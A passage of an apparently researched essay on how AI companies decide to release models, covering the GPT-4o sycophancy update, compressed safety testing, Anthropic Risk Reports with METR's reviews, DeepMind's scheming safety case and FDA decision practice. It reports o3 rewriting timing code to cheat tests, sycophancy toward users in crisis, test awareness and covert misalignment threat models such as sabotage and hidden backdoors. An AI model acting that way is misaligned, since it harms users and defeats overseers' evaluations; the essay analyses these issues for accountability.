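Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. HH was available for only a few days, so these cases are not evidence of its effects, and nobody can say how many of the people would have had a crisis anyway. But ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a rare reaction to a model's tone affects a lot of people.

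OpenAI's safety framework did not prevent the release either. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported nine days before the launch that the company no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. Keeping that category would probably not have stopped HH, since flattering individual users is a different problem from spreading propaganda.

### What OpenAI changed afterwards

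OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence came from testers' impressions and the A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give hands-on testing more weight, and let volunteers try some models early. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, but it said it would announce even small updates in future and explain their known limitations.

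GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, was less validating and pushed back more against delusional thinking. Common Sense Media and a team of Stanford psychiatrists found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, although it still missed harmful patterns that developed over long conversations. This is good evidence that OpenAI had worked on the fault, but weaker evidence about how it decides whether to launch a model.

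Some users found the new model cold. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes a series of apologies and a "strategic retreat" by OpenAI. In October, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange" over competition and told staff that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. The target doesn't break any of the new launch rules, but daily use was one of the measures on which HH had done better.

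In early 2025, the company used its deception tests mainly to track progress and rarely let them block a launch. Its later cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra over the model's behaviour is the clearest sign of change. However, it released GPT-6.2 Astra even though the model had become worse at reporting obstacles.

The cancelled model had also done badly on formal evaluations, which made the decision easier. OpenAI had promised to go further and block a model with good scores if its testers were uneasy, but there is no publicly known case of it doing so.

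### A bypassed board and shortened tests

In 2022, Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India without telling them, according to a *New Yorker* investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz (summarised in Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*). Microsoft and OpenAI had set up a joint safety board to review models before release, but Microsoft ran the test without the board's clearance and reportedly against OpenAI's advice. If this account is right, the board could stop a launch only if both companies chose to wait for its clearance.

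OpenAI drew criticism for rushing the release of the original GPT-4o in May 2024. The release was the first big test of its Preparedness Framework, and the company did the evaluations in one week. An employee complained that leaders "planned the launch after-party prior to knowing if it was safe to launch", according to a *Washington Post* report in the Sun Journal.

The party is less damning than it sounds because staff expected the model to pass, and the Preparedness team had rehearsed the tests and booked human evaluators in several cities. A member of the team told the *Post* that executives had also agreed in April to launch an earlier, already tested version if the tests turned up anything alarming. A bad result could therefore have changed what OpenAI released without moving the date.

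But the fallback would work only if one week of tests was enough to reveal a problem. The team had to warn the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to analyse the results. The team member thought the week was enough but conceded that the timing had been "squeezed" and that this was not the best way to do it. An OpenAI spokesperson denied that the company had cut corners, pointed out that it had held back some multimedia features for further safety work, and promised more time in future.

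A year later, the *Financial Times* reported that testing had become even shorter. OpenAI had tested GPT-4 for six months, but some testers had only days with o3, a more capable model released in April 2025. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) notes that the report relied on eight people familiar with the matter. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* also describes complaints that OpenAI had retrained only older, weaker models to see how dangerous an attacker could make them, and that it sometimes tested an unfinished version of a model, called a checkpoint, instead of the version it released.

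OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Johannes Heidecke, then its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

The Decoder reports that METR had three weeks, rather than days, to test o3 before release, and caught the model cheating in about 1–2% of attempts. In one case, o3 rewrote the code that timed its work to make a slow program appear fast. METR still considered three weeks short. Briefly's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quotes METR's warning that it had used only simple scaffolds and that more elicitation would probably raise the model's scores.

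Automation is a good answer to part of the criticism. A company that once needed a month to run 50 standard tests may now be able to run them overnight. But automation doesn't speed up a laboratory study with volunteers, and it doesn't give people time to notice a problem that nobody has written a test for. According to the *Financial Times* report, testers discovered some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities only after two months of testing.

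### Late and missing safety documents

OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024 and published the *GPT-4o System Card* on 8 August, 87 days later. Other companies later left similar gaps between release and publication.

| Model | Launch | Safety document | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025, after 22 days | The release was experimental; the document would come with general availability |
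| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 14 April 2025 | No separate system card | It was not a frontier model |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025, after 42 days | An adviser said that xAI had tested for dangerous abilities, but gave no results |

A company that publishes its document late may still have run the tests on time. Google said that it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before release, and xAI's adviser, Dan Hendrycks, said much the same about Grok 4. But nobody outside the companies could check the results in the first weeks of public use, when people were discovering what the models could do. When a document appears weeks later, it is also hard to tell which results the company had when it decided to go ahead.

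Google's explanation is weak because the public was already using the "experimental" version. OpenAI had a better argument for GPT-4.1, since a model that adds little to what is already available needs less scrutiny. But a company has to test a model to know that it adds little, and it could publish those results.

In City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo complained that no law required companies to tell the public what their models could do. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to make disclosures when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model, so a six-week gap between release and disclosure, like Grok 4's, would probably be illegal. However, companies and regulators may still disagree about which updates are substantial. OpenAI, for example, thought the April 2025 update to GPT-4o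 was subtle.

### Warnings in 2026

Months before the break-in at Hugging Face, two OpenAI employees emailed executives to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint of a *New York Times* report. The employees said that no new security measures followed.

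The executives were deciding how to run tests, not whether to release a model, but a release schedule had still made the testing less safe. OpenAI later said monitoring was lacking because it had underestimated the model, but the emails suggest that at least two people had noticed the gap.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for raising concerns. He also acknowledged that OpenAI needed to improve its safety work faster and said that it had slowed some development (杨, 2026, *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*).

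David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned in the autumn. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) summarises Robinson's complaint in an essay for *The Atlantic* that rushing from one launch to the next left too little room for care. Robinson also objected to "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing models, looking for problems and improving the safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes Robinson's argument that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures are getting larger as models become more capable.

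The GPT-4o update shows both the strength and the weakness of OpenAI's approach. Within hours, users found a fault that weeks of work had not prevented, and the company could restore the old version in a day. Relying on users to find faults after release is reasonable when the fault is excessive flattery, but not when it is the ability to help someone make a biological weapon.

By November, the doubts had spread to unreleased models. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources. They said many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be released safely, and some feared that executives would put profit first. The sources were anonymous, and it is hard to know how common their view is at either company.

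Six days after the article, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused general releases of new frontier models, so this is not yet a case of a company ignoring a warning. Anthropic had also told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", which is a fair reply to employees who want to reserve the strongest models for staff.

### Signs of a poor decision

Setting a release date before the test results are in is only a weak warning sign, because companies need dates to book evaluators and prepare their systems. It is more worrying if no result could change the launch. Outsiders can check whether the company named a fallback in advance, as OpenAI did in 2024, and compare the test dates with the release date. METR gave OpenAI its interim report on GPT-5 six days before the launch, which left little time to act on a bad finding.

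A company may also rely on good scores to dismiss its experts' objections. Experts are often wrong, and good measurements should sometimes overrule them, but only if the measurements address the experts' concerns. Testers worried that HH tried too hard to please people, and OpenAI responded with evidence that people liked the model, which didn't address that worry. Readers could spot this problem if the system card reported testers' objections alongside the scores.

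Labels such as "experimental", "subtle update", "not a frontier model" or "test" can also exempt a product from a review it needs. An observer can instead judge a release by how many people will use it and what has changed since the last version. The April update would have counted as a major launch based on its number of users.

Neither account of the HH decision mentions anyone whose job was to argue against release, so it is unclear whether anyone had that role. The testers raised a concern, but someone in that role could have insisted on a quick sycophancy test before the launch. Colleagues may learn to discount a person whose job is to object to everything, so the role works better if the objector can ask for a specific test. Companies seldom publish their internal disagreements, but an embedded evaluator would be more likely than the public to see them.

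### The effect of hindsight

OpenAI could not have known that HH would fail. Suppose that one update in ten has a serious fault, and that testers feel uneasy about 60% of the faulty updates and 20% of the sound ones. A warning from testers would then raise the chance of a serious fault from 10% to 25%, but three out of four warnings would be false alarms. These figures are invented, and OpenAI has not said how often its testers have disliked an update that turned out to be fine.

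A 25% chance of a fault can still be enough to justify a delay. If releasing and then withdrawing a faulty update is five times as bad as waiting a week, a delay is worthwhile once the chance of a fault exceeds 20%, provided that a week is long enough to find it. On these numbers, OpenAI should have released HH if its testers were happy and waited if they were not. It had a specific problem to test for, and a competitor had shown years earlier that such a test was possible. The decision to release looks poor even without hindsight, though less obviously so than the later ridicule suggested.

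Hindsight has a stronger effect on how we judge the emails about monitoring. Reporters looked for warnings after the break-in and found two people who had been right. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many other warnings its executives received that year, or how many of those warned of problems that never happened. Better monitoring also required more computing power. Still, the executives only had to find out whether the company was monitoring its tests, not predict a break-in.

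Hindsight can also make a decision look better than it was. No known catastrophe followed GPT-4o's release after a week of testing in May 2024, but the model was probably not capable of causing one, so the release would have seemed safe even without any testing.

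## Writing down a borderline decision so that others can check it

Hindsight would distort accounts of a release decision less if companies wrote down their reasons before they knew how the release turned out. OpenAI and three employees gave different accounts of how clearly staff had raised concerns about sycophancy before the April 2025 update to GPT-4o. A dated decision record from the launch meeting could have settled the question. Such a record should let someone who wasn't at the meeting follow the decision from the evidence to the outcome and find where they would have decided differently.

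### What the record should contain

A record starts with the question the company was trying to answer, worded specifically enough that others can check the answer. For example, the company might ask "does this version of model K, with web access, help a novice enough to reach our biology threshold?" rather than "is model K safe?", which is too broad to check.

The company next records the trigger and the date it was set. Without the date, a reader can't tell whether the company moved the trigger after seeing the result. Anthropic lowered one of its biology triggers from 4.5 critical failures to 1.8 while Claude Opus 4.6 was up for testing. Outsiders could discuss the change only because Anthropic reported both figures.

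A written decision should report the uncertainty in its results, including the uncertainty that comes from the analysts' own choices. For example, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods of analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR said it would not be surprised if the real figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. Reporting only the 1.9 would have been accurate but would have hidden most of this uncertainty.

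The record should have a separate entry for evidence against release, because readers easily miss it when it is scattered through 200 pages of results. It should also list who objected, what they wanted instead, who overruled them, and why. Job titles are enough to identify the people involved.

The record then lists the conditions, which are the safeguards that the decision relies on and the people who check that they are working. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that for eleven months after Anthropic introduced its biological-weapons classifiers with Claude Opus 4, the classifiers did not cover a large body of conversations with contractors. Anthropic disclosed this in August 2026. Somebody is more likely to find such a gap in the first week if the record names the person who checks each safeguard and lists every route into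 the model that the check covers.

Finally, the record should say what would reopen the decision, such as a new test result, an incident or simply a date.

### The documents in use

Companies publish, or should publish, a system card when they release a model, so that readers can compare it with the product they are using. The card usually covers tests in detail but includes little about disagreements. Companies also edit system cards after publication, as OpenAI did with Astra's, so readers need the original version to know what the company believed on launch day.

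OpenAI's Capabilities Report and Safeguards Report are closer to a decision record, because the Safety Advisory Group uses them in its work. But they are internal, and outsiders see only what OpenAI chooses to put in the system card.

Anthropic's Risk Reports cover more of the reasoning. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires each report to describe how the company's models might cause a catastrophe, the evidence on each possibility, and the safeguards and how well they work. Each report must also give an overall level of risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. One report examined eight specific ways a model might do lasting damage, such as poisoning the training data of its successors or hiding back doors in code.

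Separate internal reviewers criticise the draft before the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve it. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models already pose similar risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve it too. This extra approval is sensible because a company under competitive pressure will find that argument attractive. Each report must also cover changes in safeguards since the last one and whether some earlier decisions about internal use still look reasonable.

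The main gap is timing, because Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months rather than with each release. The August 2026 edition covered the period up to 15 July. When Anthropic releases a much more capable model between reports, it must explain how the model changes the analysis, and it sometimes writes a separate document, such as the *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. Readers may therefore have to consult three documents to learn why Anthropic released a particular model.

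A safety case starts with a claim, such as "this model cannot cause severe harm in this use", and divides it into smaller claims until each one rests on evidence. This layout makes a missing step easier to spot. But the argument can be complete without a record of who relied on it or for what decision.

| Document | When it appears | Who can read it | What outsiders usually miss |
|---|---|---|---|
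| System card | With a release, sometimes weeks later | Everyone | Internal objections, and which result would have changed the decision |
| Capabilities and Safeguards Reports (OpenAI) | Before the release decision | OpenAI's decision-makers | Nearly all of it, apart from the summary in the system card |
| Risk Report (Anthropic) | Every three to six months | Everyone, with redactions; most staff see the full text | Reasons for an individual release |
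| Safety case | When a developer's framework calls for it, or as research | Depends on the developer | Whether anyone used it to decide |

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy requires outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and is so heavily redacted that a reader could not judge its conclusions. In AI research, "highly capable" means that the model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Anthropic's own leadership and trustees decide whether both conditions are met. A borderline judgement that a model falls below the threshold therefore removes the requirement for outsiders to check that judgement. METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports without waiting for a finding that the conditions were met. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists changes to the company's redaction and review rules since version 3.0.

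### From a test score to "very low" risk

In the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used its staff survey to conclude that the model had not reached AI R&D-4, the threshold for replacing a junior researcher. In its February Risk Report, Anthropic then argued that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. The table lists the steps in that reasoning and what a reader has to guess at each one.

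| Step | What Anthropic reported | What the reader has to guess |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | 0.6124 on a suite where a score below 0.6 would have been reassuring | What other evidence would be good enough once the test had failed to reassure |
| Change of method | A survey of sixteen technical staff | Why their opinions should outweigh the test scores |
| The question | Could the model replace a junior researcher within three months, given better tools? | Whether the danger begins only at full replacement |
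| First answers | Five of sixteen said this was likely or already possible | How many such answers would have put the model over the threshold |
| Follow-up | None of sixteen, after Anthropic contacted the five | Whether any of the other eleven would have changed their answers too |
| Conclusion on the threshold | Not reached, though the case was "more tenuous than for any previous model" | How tenuous the case could become before the answer changed |
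| Conclusion on risk | Very low | How much of the risk depends on this threshold |

The biggest gap is in the row on first answers. If one firm "yes" was enough to put the model over the threshold, the finding depended on five follow-up conversations. If it took nine, Anthropic had no reason to hold those conversations. Either rule might be defensible, but a reader can't tell which one Anthropic applied, or whether it had one. Anthropic could have solved this by writing one sentence before the survey, such as "We will treat the model as over the threshold if two or more people still put the chance above 10% after we have questioned all sixteen." Even zero "yes" answers out of sixteen is consistent with about one in six of such staff saying yes.

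Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the first answers, because reporting only "none of sixteen" would have made the card look stronger and given outsiders much less to criticise.

Anthropic was revising the February Risk Report that METR had criticised, so METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences. It had done the same in March for the 11 February and 3 March versions of a separate report on whether Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work, a risk that Anthropic rated "very low but not negligible". METR's main objection was that the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the alignment results (METR, 2026).

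Keeping the old versions preserves the argument on which the company made its decision. If the company improves that argument after a reviewer complains, a record that shows only the final text makes the original decision look better reasoned than it was.

### METR's review of the misalignment argument

In August 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models as low. METR's assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), followed in October. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do much damage. They found Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training much less persuasive. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would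 detect a higher risk.

The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. They could therefore check whether the argument was coherent, but they couldn't check its facts against the company's records.

Anthropic laid out its argument as eight numbered claims, which makes it easier to see where it and METR differ. The first claim is that the models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly. Others are that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm from other kinds of misalignment. METR's agreement rests on something close to the first claim, and it mostly criticizes the claim about hidden misalignment.

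An invented example shows why it matters which claim a low risk estimate depends on. Suppose a catastrophe requires three things: the model is misaligned, it is able to act on this unnoticed, and the safeguards fail. The company puts the chances at 5%, 1% and 20%, each assuming the earlier conditions hold, which multiply to a risk of 0.01%. A reviewer accepts the 1% but thinks the evidence can't justify anything lower than 50% for misalignment and 60% for the safeguards failing, which gives 0.3%. Both might call their estimates low. Then a new model arrives whose chance of being able to act unnoticed is 50%. The company's estimate rises to 0.5% and the reviewer's to 15%. The estimates differ by a factor of thirty for both models, but the disagreement was easy to miss when the 1% kept both estimates small.

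An argument that a model is safe because its abilities are weak also goes out of date quickly, since the company is working hard to make its models more capable. Anthropic's report lists as limitations that models may have stronger covert abilities than the company believes and that abilities may change suddenly as models grow. Readers can use these limitations only if a company names the observation that would make it reconsider, such as a particular score on a test of acting unnoticed.

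Anthropic could redact any part of the review or veto its publication. It redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues state that their conclusions did not change during the publication process, though they made small changes after feedback from the company. A critical review published under those terms is fairly convincing evidence that the company tolerated criticism on this occasion. A run of favourable reviews would mean less, because readers would never see the ones the company had vetoed.

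### The review of Google DeepMind's safety case

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case claiming that Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developers do not share. The company argues that a model could cause such harm only if it were as good as the best humans at avoiding detection and had at least a basic understanding of its own situation. Tests suggest that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks one or the other.

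*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of the company's argument using a method from safety-critical industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Six reviewers spent about one day a week on it for three months, working mostly from published documents and with little contact with the company. They mapped the ways a model used by staff could cause harm, checked each step of the logic, searched for counterexamples and built arguments for the opposite conclusion.

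A comparison of Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 with the model card and the company's safety framework did not show whether the company had used the safety case in its release decision or had written it only as exploratory research. The company may have had no duty to use it, since its 2025 framework requires an approved safety case only for models that have reached a Critical Capability Level. But the difference matters to readers because, if the company relied on the safety case, a flaw in its argument is also a flaw in the release decision.

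The scope of the safety case is also unclear. Its claim is that the model will not cause "severe harm", but it does not define the term, so the reviewers had to supply their own definition: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties in a single incident. It does not specify whether "internal deployment" means a few research teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android and Gmail. It also does not state what would make it invalid, although the company is actively trying to improve some of the abilities that the model supposedly lacks.

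The reviewers also disputed the premise that a model needs exceptional stealth to do severe harm. Google DeepMind had reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company. In response, Barrett and colleagues cited two costly accidents in which nobody was hiding anything. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In 2012, bad code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

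CrowdStrike is a good counterexample because one change that passed through ordinary controls did enormous damage. Knight Capital is a weaker one because its loss was less than half of the reviewers' $1 billion limit. Both incidents were accidents, but if an honest mistake can get through the controls, deliberate harm disguised as a mistake probably can too, so the examples are relevant even if the safety case covers only deliberate harm.

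Two reviewers had less success with another part of the method, which was to calculate how strongly each piece of evidence supported the conclusion. They found that the exercise helped them think, but they could not do much with the numbers. The reviewers praised the safety case as unusually explicit compared with most public arguments for releasing a model. They found so many faults partly because Google DeepMind had written its reasoning down, and it would be a pity if other companies concluded that they should publish less.

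### Reasons for withholding detail

Anthropic's policy allows it to redact Risk Reports for reasons that include complying with the law and protecting intellectual property, public safety and people's privacy. Anthropic said it redacted some passages of a 2025 pilot report on sabotage because they would increase the risk of misuse, and others because they would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough benefit to the public.

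A company can justify withholding which steps of a virus protocol a model got right, because those details could help someone make the virus. It can still report, for example, that the model scored 52% against a trigger of 60%, or that two of its five biologists wanted to wait, since neither fact would help anyone do that. Privacy rarely justifies leaving out a disagreement, since a record can give people's roles instead of their names. Companies also have a good reason to withhold test questions, because the next model may learn the answers from the internet.

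Commercial secrecy is harder to assess. In its November assessment of research at Anthropic, METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is partly a safety argument, since faster rivals could make the race more dangerous. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead, and outsiders cannot tell how much each motive mattered.

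METR had spent eleven weeks on that assessment and held about fifteen interviews, so it knew far more than when it reviewed the misalignment argument from a single document. This access gave METR a better basis for its conclusions, but the public had to take more on trust. METR tried to reduce this problem by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. For its review of the Risk Report's section on automated research, the terms also allowed METR to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material.

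The public version of the August Risk Report said that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a speedup above two plausible. Commercial secrecy does not seem to explain why the public version left out this uncertainty. Using the private figures, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

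The number matters because version 3.0 had set the threshold for a highly capable model at two years of progress in one year. Readers would learn from "roughly two" that the company was close to the threshold and unsure which side it was on, while a competitor would learn almost nothing beyond what it could learn from "not yet by a factor of 2". In a borderline case, that uncertainty is the most important thing for a public version to include.

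Something similar happened with the misalignment argument. Jurkovic and colleagues saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, and these led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Two cases are not enough to show that Anthropic uses redaction to look safer, and a company set on hiding bad news would probably not have disclosed as much as Anthropic did. The same report disclosed the contractor chats, and Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* credits the company with volunteering much more, including an episode in which unrestricted agents had unmonitored access to sensitive resources.

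Readers still need to know whether the redacted evidence supports the company's case. Version 3.0 already calls for outside reviewers to comment on the scope of the redactions, the reasons for them, and whether they affect any disagreement with the company. Reviewers could also say whether each redacted passage strengthens or weakens the company's case, which would rarely reveal a secret. To do this, they need both the redacted and unredacted versions. Anthropic supplied both for the pilot report, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). For the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, METR (2026) saw five redacted passages and got answers to more than two dozen questions. Anthropic's policy also gives most employees the full text, so they could object if the public version were misleading. The FDA publishes much of its reviewers' reasoning even though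 drug makers also have trade secrets.

### A record for model K

Here is how model K's developer might record a decision to release it without biology answers.

| Entry | Record |
|---|---|
| Question | Does K, with web access, help a novice enough to reach the company's biology threshold? If it might, on what terms can the company release it? |
| Trigger | 60% on the laboratory-plans test, set on 12 January, before testing began. The company set no trigger for the quiz or the volunteer trial and should have done. |
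| Results | Quiz: better than most experts. Laboratory plans: 52%, up from 45% a week earlier, after an engineer rewrote the instructions. Trial: 5 of 12 succeeded with K and 3 of 12 without it, a gain of 17 points (95% interval: −19 to +48). Filters: attackers got through in 2 of 200 attempts. |
| Evidence against release | One week of rewriting added 7 points, and another 8 would reach the trigger. The trial cannot exclude a large benefit to novices. |
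| Judgement | The company cannot rule out the threshold and will treat K as above it. Staff estimates of the chance that K really is above it range from 10% to 35%. |
| Disagreement | The head of biology testing wanted to wait until the score stopped rising. The product lead wanted full release with filters. The chief executive chose a release without biology answers, because the doubt is confined to biology. The head of biology testing accepts this but expects users to find ways around the block. |
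| Conditions | No biology answers in the general release. Full access for four vetted laboratories. The security lead checks every Monday that the block works on all routes into K, including staff and contractor accounts. |
| Reopening | The company will restore biology answers if a trial with 200 volunteers puts the top of the 95% interval for K's benefit below 20 points. It will meet within a day if anyone gets past the block or the laboratory-plans score reaches 60%. It will review the decision on 1 June in any case. |
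| Withheld | How the attackers got past the filters, because others could copy them. The missing detail makes the safeguards look somewhat weaker. |

A reopening condition is useful only if the evidence could meet it, as it could here. With 100 volunteers in each group, and about a quarter succeeding without K, the interval would extend about 12 points on either side of the observed gain. K could therefore pass with an observed gain of up to about 7 points. If K gives no help, it would pass nearly nine times in ten. If it actually raises a novice's chance of success by 20 points, it would pass only about 3% of the time. Anyone who thinks 20 points is too lenient can object before the trial starts.

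## How the US drug regulator decides when the evidence is mixed

The record for model K is invented, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has published real documents of this kind for decades. A company needs FDA approval to sell a new drug in the United States, and the evidence for a drug can be as mixed as K's test results. In hard cases, the FDA can consult an advisory committee of outside experts, who question the company and the FDA's own staff in public and then vote.

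### From application to decision

The company submits its trial results to the FDA when it applies for approval. The law requires "substantial evidence" from adequate and well-controlled studies that the drug works, and the FDA must also find the drug safe enough for its intended use. The agency's doctors, statisticians, pharmacologists and other specialists each review their part of the application. They usually have data on individual patients, so they can redo the company's calculations. For a drug with a new active ingredient, the agency aims to decide within about a year, or eight months if the drug has priority.

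The FDA's standard of proof is partly numerical. By convention, a trial succeeds if a useless drug would produce a result that good no more than 2.5% of the time. The FDA traditionally expected two successful trials, and a useless drug would pass both once in 1,600 attempts. Marty Makary, who became commissioner in 2025, reduced the default to one trial, according to AgencyIQ's *Policy and promises*. A useless drug would pass a single trial once in 40 attempts, so the supporting evidence now matters more. AI companies seldom say how often a dangerous model would pass their safety tests.

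If a drug has a new active ingredient, the FDA must either consult an advisory committee or explain in its decision letter why it did not. In a study of 482 new drugs described by RAPS, a society for people who work in regulation, the share that went to a committee before approval fell from 59% in 2011 to 6% in 2021.

An FDA advisory committee typically has about 15 members, mostly doctors and scientists, with some patient and consumer representatives. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* found that about half are temporary members. Members declare their financial interests, and the FDA can exclude someone with a conflict or publish a waiver if it needs that person's expertise. In April 2025 the FDA also restricted membership for employees of the companies it regulates, with rare exceptions when only a company employee has the necessary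 expertise.

Before the meeting, the company and the FDA's staff normally each publish a briefing paper, and the staff can be blunt in theirs. In July 2026, a committee was due to discuss RP1, an engineered virus that doctors inject into melanoma tumours. The briefing documents suggested that the statistical method its maker, Replimune, used had inflated the results. Carey reports in *Replimune's rollercoaster* that the company's shares fell by about 38%.

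At the meeting, both sides present their case and take questions. Members of the public have at least an hour to speak, and many of the speakers are patients or their relatives. The committee then votes on questions the FDA has written. In its voting guidance, the FDA rejects secret ballots because the public should know each expert's opinion. It also discusses the worry that voting in turn could compromise the result, presumably because later members might follow earlier ones. According to the trade magazine CLP, the FDA proposed that all members vote at once and that the record show how each one voted.

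Members then explain their votes. *Difficulty With Binary Voting Among FDA Oncology Advisory Committee Members* (Greenberg, Hopen and colleagues, 2025) studied 1,021 votes by the FDA's cancer committee between 2008 and 2022 and found that 97% came with an explanation. Only 9.3% of the explanations described the choice as difficult, though one member said "It was 51-49 in my head". Members reported difficulty more often when asked whether a drug needed a randomised trial (about 15% of the time) than when asked whether the FDA should approve it (about 4%).

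The vote is only advice. A senior FDA official makes the decision and may disagree with the committee, the staff or both.

### Between approval and refusal

If the FDA does not approve an application, it sends the company a complete response letter, which lists what is wrong and, where possible, how to fix it. The company can then run another trial or correct its analysis and apply again. The letters are not always clear. Perry Sternberg, whose company Sydnexis was refused approval for a children's eye treatment, told BioSpace that he "couldn't really get an answer" about the reviewers' concern.

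The FDA can also approve a drug provisionally, through accelerated approval. The drug must treat a serious condition and affect a measure, such as tumour size, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then confirm the benefit in a further trial, and the FDA can withdraw approval if the company fails to do so. A 2022 law lets the agency require this trial to be under way before it grants approval.

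RP1 took this route after two refusals. Carey reports in *Replimune's RP-1 for melanoma wins over FDA adcom* that on 30 July 2026 the committee voted 10–3 that RP1's trial results were "evaluable and clinically meaningful". The FDA approved the drug a week later. Gardner (2026) explains in *Replimune rebounds to win FDA approval of melanoma drug* that RP1 can stay on the market only if a larger trial succeeds. That trial compares RP1 with other treatments, which the first trial did not, and should produce results in late 2027.

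Third, the FDA can restrict a drug's distribution through a risk evaluation and mitigation strategy. Thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, is available in the United States only through certified prescribers and pharmacies, and patients who could become pregnant must take regular pregnancy tests. This resembles releasing an AI model only to vetted users, except that the FDA can enforce the conditions.

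### When reviewers and their superiors disagree

FDA regulations require the file on a significant decision to show any serious differences of opinion and how the agency resolved them. Employees who worked on the matter can add a memo with their own views. If a manager overrules them, they can appeal to more senior managers and eventually to a scientific dispute board, which advises the commissioner.

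The agency must publish its reviews of a new drug within 30 days of approving it, so outsiders can count these disagreements. *Disagreements Within the US Food and Drug Administration* (MacGregor, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) examined all 174 new drugs approved from 2011 to 2015 and found at least one recorded disagreement for 42 (24%). Most concerned the terms of approval, such as warnings or further studies, but for 12 drugs there was disagreement about whether to approve them at all. The FDA attached further requirements or distribution controls to 11 of those 12.

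The study covers only approved drugs and written disagreements, so the true number is probably higher. MacGregor and colleagues also worried that the FDA had begun to replace separate reviews by each discipline with a single integrated review, which could hide who had disagreed.

### Eteplirsen, aducanumab and MDMA

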